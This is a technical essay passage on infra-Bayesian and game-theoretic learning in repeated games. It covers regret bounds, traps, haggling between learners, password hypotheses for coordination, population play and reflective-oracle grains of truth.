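A small change to the learner limits her losses to the twin. She can still follow pure policies, but only under hypotheses whose value is above 0. Once play has refuted all of those, she tosses a fair coin in every later round. Against the twin, she loses at most 45 rounds and then breaks even on average. At a discount factor of 0.9999, that is a loss of at most 0.0045 a round.

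If she could randomise under every hypothesis, the model with pairs would be worth 1/2 again instead of about 0, but the proof would have to allow for luck within each cycle. If the hypotheses also contained probabilities, she would need statistical tests to decide when the evidence refutes one. The essay leaves probabilistic hypotheses for future work.

### Opponents who never forgive

Step 3 of the proof assumes that the player can get back to the starting state of any hypothesis. The essay calls such hypotheses *resettable*. Tit-for-tat is resettable, because a player who has defected can cooperate once, and tit-for-tat will cooperate again in the following round. The *grim* strategy is not resettable, because it cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

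Suppose the learner's list contains "he always cooperates", "he plays grim" and the vacuous hypothesis. She can earn 2 by defecting in every round under the first, and 1 by always cooperating under the second. She tries the more valuable hypothesis first and defects. If her opponent actually plays grim, he defects and she earns 0 from round two onwards, although a true hypothesis on her list was worth 1 at the start.

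No other algorithm can solve this problem, because the two opponents behave identically until she defects, and she can't tell them apart without risking grim's punishment. Suppose she cooperates for some share x of her discounted lifetime and then defects. Her regret is about x if he always cooperates, because she loses 1 a round while she cooperates, and about 1 − x if he plays grim, because she loses 1 a round once she defects. One of these regrets is always about 1/2 or more, however patient she is, so the class isn't learnable. She can still use a prior to choose, and defecting at once is better in expectation if she gives "he always cooperates" more than about half the weight, but this doesn't guarantee her low regret under each hypothesis separately.

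Learning theorists call an action with irreversible consequences a *trap*. Matolcsi points out that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there might be traps, and that infra-Bayesianism was never meant to provide one. The essay on haggling notes that conditions weaker than resettability would also be enough.

Removing grim from the list makes the guarantee valid again but doesn't help her against an opponent who plays grim. If the only true hypothesis left is the vacuous one, the guarantee is 0, and she can still lose his cooperation in round one.

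### How fast learners can reach the value

In two works, Kosoy and a co-author measure a learner's regret over T rounds without discounting. This regret is T times the value of a true model, minus the learner's expected total payoff.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy studies a player who repeatedly chooses among options, each with a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the set for the option she chose. In the main class in the thesis, the constraints on the outcomes are linear in the unknown parameters. As a small constructed example, suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock with a fixed probability z, unknown to the player, and divides the rest between paper and scissors however he likes. The player's options are all the mixtures of her three actions. If z is 1/2, she can secure 1/6 a round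 by playing paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, while always playing paper would secure 0.

With Z for the dimension of the parameter space and W for the number of constraints, Kosoy's bound on regret grows like

Z² × √(WT),

apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on the geometry of the constraints. The number of options doesn't enter the bound. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reduce Z² to Z. In both cases, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

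The algorithm that achieves the newer bound uses a betting market like the one in the earlier forecasting theorem, so its forecasts are consistent with every true model in nearly all rounds. Its total error grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, as it does for a Bayesian learner.

A forecast can be consistent with the true models and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a true model implies that an option yields at least 0.7, and the option always yields 0.8, but the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast never violates the model, yet it is too optimistic, and the player may choose this option over a better one. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic gambler to the market, who profits whenever payoffs fall short of the forecast. In each round the player then chooses a mixture that either does well according to the forecast or tests the models that imply a higher payoff.

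Both results cover opponents with memory, and Appel and Kosoy state that the opponent may react to the entire history and change his behaviour over time. But each model describes a single round, so it can express only constraints that hold in every round regardless of the past. An opponent who plays tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, so the only true model of this kind allows both, and in the prisoner's dilemma that model guarantees the learner a payoff of 0.

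For players with few actions, older methods already guarantee this much. Kosoy's thesis notes that standard algorithms for *adversarial bandits* earn nearly as much as the best fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. Their regret grows like the square root of the product of T and the number of actions. If a single-round model is true, the strategy that secures its value would have earned at least that value on average. The best fixed action does at least as well as any fixed mixture, so the standard learner earns nearly the value of every true single-round model without using any models. She also withstands the evil twin in matching pennies.

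Partial models add more when the opponent's reactions matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any given move. A learner who compares herself with the best fixed action therefore ends up defecting in almost every round, and she earns about 0 against tit-for-tat.

Appel and Kosoy also treat games that come in *episodes* of fixed length, where a model can describe how the opponent reacts within an episode. Suppose an episode has ten rounds, and the model requires the opponent to copy the player's previous action in every round but the first. The player can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. In the worst case she earns −1 in the first round, 1 in each of the next eight, and 2 in the last, for a total of 9, or 0.9 a round.

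For episodes of length H with S states and A actions, their regret over T episodes grows like

H × √(S³AT),

again apart from logarithms. An earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. In the tit-for-tat example, with three states and two actions, the new bound falls below the largest possible payoff only after about 5,400 episodes, or 54,000 rounds, even if we ignore constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve the same rate. They compare the learner with the value of a true model because a comparison with the best policy in hindsight would lead to regret that grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

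The opponent may remember earlier episodes, but the models can't represent how he reacts to them. Matolcsi reports a more general theorem of Kosoy's that allows for lasting memory. It covers models with finitely many hidden states in which the player can get from any state to any other with probability one, whatever the opponent does within the model. Every class of such models is learnable, even if the models contain probabilities, but the theorem gives no rate.

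### Are the guarantees strong enough?

Matolcsi concludes that the performance guarantees anyone can currently prove for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", although the theory may be a step in the right direction. The main criticism is that a learner can have low regret and still behave foolishly when its opponent is kinder than the worst case.

An example adapted from the essay shows the problem. A player loses 2 whenever her opponent shows tails, and she can also make a pointless payment of 1 in any round. Her strategy is to pay as long as he alternates between heads and tails, and to stop forever once he breaks the pattern. Suppose her models constrain only his probability of tails in each round. If a model lets him show tails every time, she can lose 2 a round that way. She also loses an average of 2 a round if he alternates, half from tails and half from the payments, so he gains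 nothing by exploiting her habit. If a model doesn't let him choose both sides with certainty, he can't keep alternating for long. Her strategy therefore has low regret under every model. Yet against an opponent who does alternate, she loses an average of 2 a round when she could lose only 1 by never paying.

Adding a model of alternating opponents removes this mistake, but she could make it again with another pattern. Matolcsi's harder example is an opponent who shows tails exactly in the rounds whose number isn't divisible by any square above 1. No finite machine produces this sequence, so a learner with precise finite-state models might repeat the mistake forever. Partial models do better. One requires heads in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the other rounds open. An opponent bound by this model could show tails in about 67 percent of rounds, while the pattern has tails in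 about 61 percent. By following the pattern he would give up only about 0.12 a round and make her waste 1. Her worst case under the model would then be much worse than necessary, so a learner with low regret can't keep making this mistake.

Matolcsi regards this as a real improvement over classical theory. But it is unclear how detailed the models must be to cover the opponents and environments a player is likely to meet, or whether a list of such models could fit inside an agent smaller than its environment.

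The essay illustrates the remaining problem with an agent who has learned that a hot stove always burns her. She expects the worst possible outcome from anything she has no model of. If several good things happen that none of her models explains, low regret no longer prevents her from touching the stove. One proposed solution is to add models that limit how bad everything else can be on average. But an average over a fixed number of rounds fails if good and bad periods keep getting longer. An average over the agent's whole life depends on the discount factor, and models that depend on it can make learning impossible. For example, she would have to spend half her life being burned to test whether the stove then starts producing gold.

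In the comments on the essay, one reader replied that an agent who touches the stove is exploring, and that nobody can learn without exploring. Matolcsi answered that the agent has already seen the stove burn her many times, and that good weather shouldn't cancel what she has learned. The reader conceded that the regret bound alone doesn't stop her from touching it again, but argued that natural algorithms would. A learner who picks a plausible hypothesis and follows its optimal policy has reason to touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes it worthwhile. This describes the haggling algorithm well if the optimal policy remains sensible after good luck, but the maxmin rule doesn't ensure that it does.

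The same reader suggested requiring policies that remain optimal when a little random noise is added to the model, then withdrew the suggestion in that form. Two models can both be true, one more specific than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal under both. An action that slightly harms the agent looks pointless under the vacuous model, but under a more specific true model it may make the opponent behave better. The reader tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough list of models can never permanently rule out touching the stove, because it might always have some benefit she hasn't yet tested.

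## What happens when two such learners meet

The guarantees in the previous section hold against every opponent, including a learner of the same kind. In a zero-sum game, they limit each player's gains as well as losses, because one player wins what the other loses. Suppose two players of matching pennies use the modified haggling algorithm, which tosses a fair coin once play has refuted every hypothesis worth more than 0. With 10 hypotheses of at most 5 states and a discount factor δ of 0.9999, the earlier bound limits each player's average loss to 0.15 a round, so neither can win more than 0.15 a round on average. As δ approaches 1, both players' average payoffs approach 0, the value of the game.

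A short unpublished argument shows that both learners end up tossing a fair coin in every round. If both kept a hypothesis worth more than 0 forever, both would average more than 0 in the long run, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to 0. At least one of them therefore runs out of such hypotheses and ends up tossing a coin. Nobody can average more than 0 against a fair coin, so with probability one the other player's hypotheses worth more than 0 also fail, and she starts tossing a coin too. They are then playing the equilibrium of matching pennies, although neither has learned to predict the other.

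Two learners who meet in matching pennies gain nothing from learning. A player who wanted only the value of the game could have tossed a coin from the start. *Best of Both Worlds* describes the trade-off between a fixed strategy of this kind, which loses nothing on average but can miss the chance to beat a weak opponent systematically, and a learning algorithm, which beats weak opponents but may lose a lot while it learns.

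In other games, both players could earn much more than each can secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each can secure 0, but both get 1 if they cooperate. The guarantees don't ensure these higher payoffs, because the other learner's strategy may satisfy none of a player's hypotheses except the vacuous one. The learners' payoffs then depend on how they choose among their hypotheses.

### Haggling in the prisoner's dilemma

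*Infra-Bayesian haggling* is named for how its learners behave when they meet. Each starts with the most valuable hypothesis on her list and drops it only when play refutes it. The essay calls the value of her current hypothesis her *demand*.

With the payoffs used earlier, the most valuable hypothesis in the prisoner's dilemma is that the other player always cooperates. It is worth 2 to a player who defects every time. Both players therefore defect in round one, which disproves the hypothesis for both. They move on to more complicated hypotheses under which they can still exploit the other player most of the time, but these fail too, because each is trying to exploit the other. As both players run out of high-value hypotheses, they turn to less valuable ones.

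Some pairs of demands can never be met together. If x and y are the players' long-run average payoffs, then

2x + y ≤ 3  and  x + 2y ≤ 3,

because for every 0.1 that one player earns above 1, the other has to give up at least 0.2. Demands of 2 and 2 break both conditions, and so do demands of 1.5 and 1.5. As long as the demands are incompatible, at least one player's hypothesis has to fail eventually.

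If the players' priors are similar, their demands fall together until both reach about 1, and the players may then start to cooperate. If one player has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses, her demand falls a little faster. According to the essay, they will probably end up cooperating in some rounds, while in the rest she cooperates and the other player defects.

If her prior is very different and she has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, her demand can drop to 0 while the other player still demands a lot. She might then settle on always cooperating while he defects every second round, which earns her 0 and him 1.5. But the vacuous hypothesis is also worth 0, it is simple, and nothing can refute it. According to the essay, she is therefore more likely to adopt it and defect forever, which leaves both players with 0.

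These outcomes are informal predictions, not theorems. If they are right, a player can gain by starting with slightly more ambitious hypotheses than her opponent, but she risks ending up with nothing if the gap is too large.

### How two learners can start cooperating

Two players who both demand 1 still have to start cooperating at the same time. If one starts while the other is trying something else, the cooperator sees a defection and may discard a hypothesis that would have worked a few rounds later.

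The essay's solution is the *password hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, the other player may do anything until the learner has played a particular sequence of actions, the password. He then plays his part of a *Pareto-efficient* outcome (one where no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off) for as long as she plays hers. If she deviates, she has to enter the password again. Partial models matter here because they let the hypothesis make no prediction about what he does while she is entering the password, so nothing he does then can refute it.

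In the stag hunt, the simplest example, two hunters each go after a stag or a rabbit. A rabbit is worth 1 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 3 to each hunter, but they catch it only if both hunt it. Suppose Alice's password is "rabbit, stag" and Bob's is "rabbit, rabbit, rabbit". Alice finishes entering hers in round two and expects Bob to hunt the stag in round three. Bob is still entering his and hunts a rabbit, so her hypothesis fails.

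Bob has now finished, so he hunts stag in round four and expects Alice to do the same. Suppose her next password is "stag, stag, stag". She happened to hunt stag in rounds two and three, so she hunts stag again in round four to complete it. This fits Bob's hypothesis, and from round five on both expect a stag hunt and get one. If her new password had required a rabbit in round four, Bob's hypothesis would have failed. A learner can also rule out a password without deliberately trying it. Alice's disappointment in round three rules out the one-action password "stag", because she had already completed it in round two.

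The essay conjectures that this process works in any game with a unique Pareto-efficient outcome. Suppose each player's hypotheses have at most N states, password hypotheses keep at least a fixed share α of the prior weight as N grows, and password lengths vary enough. Then the players should settle on the efficient outcome with probability approaching 1 as N goes to infinity.

The argument for the conjecture is that the players have many chances to finish a password at the same time. Each player finishes a new password about once every N/α rounds. If N is 20 and α is 0.1, that is once every 200 rounds, and there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 combinations of times at which the two players could finish. Each has about a million passwords to try, so they will probably finish together before they run out. If N is 10, there are 10,000 combinations but only about a thousand passwords, which is why the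 conjecture concerns large N.

This argument treats the finishing times as random, although they depend on how the two players' hypotheses refute each other. Even if we accept it, coordination could be slow. If the finishing times were independent and evenly spread over a period of 200 rounds, they would coincide about once every 200 periods, or 40,000 rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the rounds after the first 40,000 carry less than 2 percent of the total weight, so the players would have to be far more patient to benefit much.

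The argument also assumes that long and short passwords are equally valuable, which is exactly true only in the limit of perfect patience. If the hunters compared discounted values exactly, "the other always hunts stag" would have a higher value than any hypothesis in which he hunts a few rabbits first. Two hunters with this hypothesis on their lists would hunt stag together from round one. The stag hunt is therefore an easy case, and passwords matter more where the players' first demands conflict.

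### What is proved about the outcome

Both players must eventually stop switching hypotheses, because each has finitely many and never returns to one that play has refuted. Both then follow fixed policies on finite-state machines, so their play must start to repeat. The essay calls the repeating pattern a *stable cycle*.

Once play settles into a stable cycle, whether the players can predict each other depends on the hypotheses they end up with. If both hold password hypotheses and have entered their passwords, each player's hypothesis specifies the other's next action, and every forecast is correct. A player who has fallen back on the vacuous hypothesis makes no forecast, even if her opponent has defected for a million rounds.

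A second conjecture is that in the stable cycles of two-player games, either the outcome is close to Pareto-efficient, or one player gets only what she can secure alone while the other plays a best response to her. The reasoning is that demands start too high and fall gradually, so the players should settle roughly when their demands first become compatible, unless one player's demand falls to what she can secure alone before then.

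Compatible demands don't guarantee an agreement. By the time the players' demands are compatible, they may have refuted many of the password hypotheses they need. If an efficient outcome requires a pattern, such as taking turns, the players also have to be at the same point in it. The essay suggests loosening the password hypotheses to allow small deviations, but it doesn't prove that this is enough.

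Kosoy, who supplied the essay's original idea and guided the work on it, has since reviewed it and acknowledges that she is hardly impartial. She considers it a potentially important step, but says that the convergence argument is pretty informal and that there isn't even a rigorous conjecture yet. She calls the predicted outcomes *haggling equilibria*. Every two-player game has a Pareto-efficient haggling equilibrium, but she doesn't know whether every game with more players does.

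Part of the appeal of a theorem on haggling is that it could narrow down the outcomes of repeated games, where Nash equilibrium rules out little. According to the *folk theorem*, patient players can get almost any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs in some equilibrium, including very inefficient ones. Kosoy sees two ways to complete the theory. One is to require convergence to haggling equilibria and look for efficient algorithms that achieve it. The other is to show that convergence follows from requirements on a single learner, such as low regret. She also notes that haggling resembles older "aspiration-based" algorithms, in which players adjust the payoff they are willing to settle for.

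### When there are three players

With three players, haggling can end badly even if everything goes to plan. In one of the essay's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If they ask for 3, 3 and 1, or for 1, 1 and 3, they all get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it, and Charlie gets 0 whatever he asks for. Otherwise, all three get 0.

All three begin by asking for 3. If they lower their demands at a similar rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 at about the same time. Nothing Charlie does can then affect their payoffs or refute their hypotheses, so they stay there. The outcome is 2, 2 and 0, although 3, 3 and 1 would be better for everyone. To reach the better outcome, Charlie would have had to come down to 1 while the other two were still asking for 3.

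In another example, each of three players names a partner. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets 0. If no two players name each other, all three get 1/3. Haggling leads two players to pair up, since 5/12 is more than 1/3. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, but before the game each player has a 2/3 chance of being in the pair, so her expected payoff is 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, which is less than the 1/3 she would get if no one paired up.

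In the essay, such a group is a coalition, which can form once its members can guarantee their demands whatever the other players do. The remaining players then have to bargain over what is left.

### Which of these games Nachbar's theorem covers

Cooperation between haggling learners would be more impressive in games that Nachbar's theorem covers. For patient players, the theorem requires M, the most a player can secure with a single action, to be below her minmax payoff m. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where both are 0. It also excludes the stag hunt, where both are 1, because a hunter can secure 1 by hunting rabbits and her opponent can hold her to 1 by doing the same. The theorem's version for impatient players covers the stag hunt, because neither action is weakly dominant, but the haggling conjectures are about very patient players.

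Battle of the sexes is different because M is 0 and m is 2/3. The essay describes it as a game between two friends who prefer different pubs, and predicts that they will end up dividing their evenings between the two. In the concert and football version, each player starts by demanding 2 and goes to their own favourite. Their payoffs can total at most 3 a round, so they have to lower their demands. If they do so at the same rate, they arrive at 1.5 each and take turns.

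The players discussed earlier, who had a convention and a vacuous set, fell back to 2/3 forever after one missed evening. Haggling learners lose only the hypotheses that the missed evening refutes and can try another convention. Their priors don't need to agree on a convention in advance, but they must favour some of the same outcomes. The essay suggests that favouring simple hypotheses in the prior would help. For example, if three people could win a prize by all writing the letters A, B and C in the same order, most would write ABC.

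Success in this game wouldn't contradict Nachbar's theorem. Suppose each player considers only opponent strategies that a machine with at most N states can carry out. These sets of strategies are diverse in his sense but inconsistent, because a haggling learner's own plan needs far more than N states. The two players can still end up in a cycle that both predict correctly, which the theorem allows.

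The extension of the theorem to maxmin players doesn't apply either, because a haggling learner doesn't maximise her worst case over one fixed set of beliefs. She replaces hypotheses that fail, as do Foster and Young's hypothesis-testing players, who use precise hypotheses. If the conjectures are true, the search procedure will be at least as much of the reason as the sets.

### Playing against a population

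Changing the game so that players no longer face the same opponent every round also avoids the difficulty. A research plan from Kosoy's stream, cited earlier on doubts about the maxmin payoff, describes a setting with a large population of agents for each role in the game. In every round, each agent plays against randomly chosen members of the other populations, then survives with probability δ. If it dies, a newborn with no memories replaces it. With δ at 0.99, one agent in a hundred is newborn and the average agent has played 99 rounds.

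The agents' learning rules turn the distribution of memories in each population into the next round's distribution. The plan includes a proof that some distribution stays exactly the same from one round to the next. The proof considers only distributions with the right proportions of young and old agents. It shows that these form a compact convex set and that the map from one round to the next is continuous, then applies a standard fixed-point theorem.

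At a fixed point, every agent faces independent draws from an unchanging mix of opponents, so it can learn how often opponents play each action by counting. As δ approaches 1, nearly all agents live long enough to do so. If their learning rule approaches a best response to independent draws, the average play of the populations approaches a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

Single priors are enough when agents keep meeting new opponents. Fictitious play works, and so does any Bayesian agent whose prior includes all such independent processes. The feedback loop disappears because an agent's actions have almost no effect on the opponents it will meet later. An evil twin would need to know its victim's history, but a stranger doesn't know it.

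In matching pennies, these agents learn to predict the population but not an individual opponent. Suppose every agent shows the side that its record favours and tosses a coin if there is a tie. By symmetry, there is a fixed point at which half of each population shows heads. After a hundred rounds, an agent forecasts heads with a probability close to 1/2, which is the right forecast for a random stranger. But most strangers have a record that favours one side, so each of them is certain to show heads or certain to show tails, and the agent can't tell which.

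The plan leaves open whether populations approach a fixed point, and whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to one. *Learning and Equilibrium*, a survey of learning in games, describes a similar situation for players randomly matched with anonymous opponents. If players observe their opponents' complete strategies after each round, fairly simple rules do well in the worst case, and every steady state is an equilibrium. If players see only what happens in a game with several moves, they can keep wrong beliefs about what would have happened otherwise, so a steady state need not be a Nash equilibrium.

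Playing against strangers also removes the reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent will never meet the same opponent again. Learning therefore leads the populations to defect. The haggling essay considers a variant in which agents can inspect their opponents' memories. Two players who meet only once still can't secure an efficient outcome, and the essay concludes that this case needs a new idea.

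### Opponents whose actions are only partly visible

The players so far see every action and are uncertain only about the strategy behind it. Ehud Lehrer and Eilon Solan studied players who don't see everything. In their *partially specified equilibrium*, each player knows only some facts about the other's mixed strategy and plays a best response to the worst case consistent with those facts.

A constructed example uses rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose each player learns only whether the other played rock. If he plays rock a third of the time, her credal set contains every strategy that does so, however it divides the rest between paper and scissors. If she plays rock with probability r and he plays paper with probability x, her expected payoff is

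(x − 1/3)(1 − 3r).

She can guarantee 0 by playing rock with probability r = 1/3, and any other choice of r could lose. She doesn't care how she divides the remaining two thirds between paper and scissors. Any two strategies that play rock a third of the time are therefore in partially specified equilibrium.

Suppose he never plays scissors and plays paper two thirds of the time. She could earn 1/3 a round by always playing scissors, but she cannot discover this. Her set has shrunk as far as her observations allow, and it is sensible for her to hedge against the possibilities that remain.

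Lehrer and Solan devised a procedure that lets players learn a correlated version of this equilibrium without coordinating. Each player looks back at the rounds in which she used a given mixed action and asks whether another mixed action would have had a better worst case, given what she observed in those rounds. The players adjust their play so that, in the long run, they have no such regrets.

This is a rare positive result on players who all respond to the worst case, but it doesn't solve the grain-of-truth problem, because it concerns long-run frequencies of play and doesn't show that next-round forecasts become accurate. Players who see every action know the frequencies exactly in the long run, so their sets shrink to a point and the equilibrium becomes an ordinary correlated one. The ignorance that remains comes from what players can't see, whereas Nachbar's players can't anticipate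 each other's strategies even though they see every action.

### Precise priors with a shared oracle

The main alternative to partial models is the 2016 solution by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, which keeps single priors and relies on reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends and corrects that solution.

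A player can ask the oracle whether a given program will show heads with a probability above some number p. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if the two are equal. A program could ask whether its own probability of heads is above 1/2, then show tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A definite yes would make heads impossible and a definite no would make heads certain, so both would be wrong. The only consistent answer is yes half of the time, which makes the probability of heads 1/2 and so allows the oracle to answer at random. Randomizing therefore lets the oracle handle a program that does whatever is forecast as less likely, which defeats every ordinary forecasting rule.

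The construction of a grain of truth has four steps.

1. List all programs that can toss coins and consult the oracle. Some of them never finish, but the oracle fills in the missing probabilities, so every program defines a complete strategy.
2. Build a belief that gives every strategy on the list some weight. The oracle makes it possible to write this belief as a program, so it is on the list too.
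3. Find a best response to the belief. A program can use the oracle to compare the values of two actions, and if they are equal, the oracle's random answer makes the choice. The best response is therefore on the list as well.
4. Let each player hold this belief about the others and play a best response to it. Everyone then gives some weight to what everyone else is doing.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies, so in any repeated game with computable payoffs, play almost surely comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two very impatient players each come to choose heads with probability close to one half. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

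Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper neither fully stated nor proved this result. It concentrated on unknown games, where a player who maximises her expected payoff may never explore because she considers it too dangerous. For that case, they show that if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that each player's strategy is an approximate best response approaches 1 in any computable game. The players don't need to know at first that others exist.

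The strategies in these results are also *limit-computable*, which means a computer can produce a series of guesses that converge to the right probabilities, but there is no way to compute how close any given guess is. The construction is therefore closer to computable than the word "oracle" suggests, though nobody could run it as it stands.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't contradict these results, because it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range, and almost all such payoffs are uncomputable. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can complete unfinished programs in a way that makes heads and tails exactly equally valuable in matching pennies. The players' beliefs then make them indifferent between the two, which has probability zero in Foster and Young's model.

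Kosoy's objection that all players must share one oracle out of many is still the most serious. The choice of oracle makes a large difference because every probability distribution over sequences, even an uncomputable one, is computable with some reflective oracle. If Alice and Bob had different oracles, Bob's strategy might not be on Alice's list.

Wyeth and colleagues largely accept this. They call the assumption critical and say it is hard to justify in general. They think it is more reasonable for an agent predicting its own behaviour, and speculate that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. A player can still learn to predict opponents who use no oracle, because her list contains every ordinary computable strategy whichever oracle she has. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the list always contains anything more.
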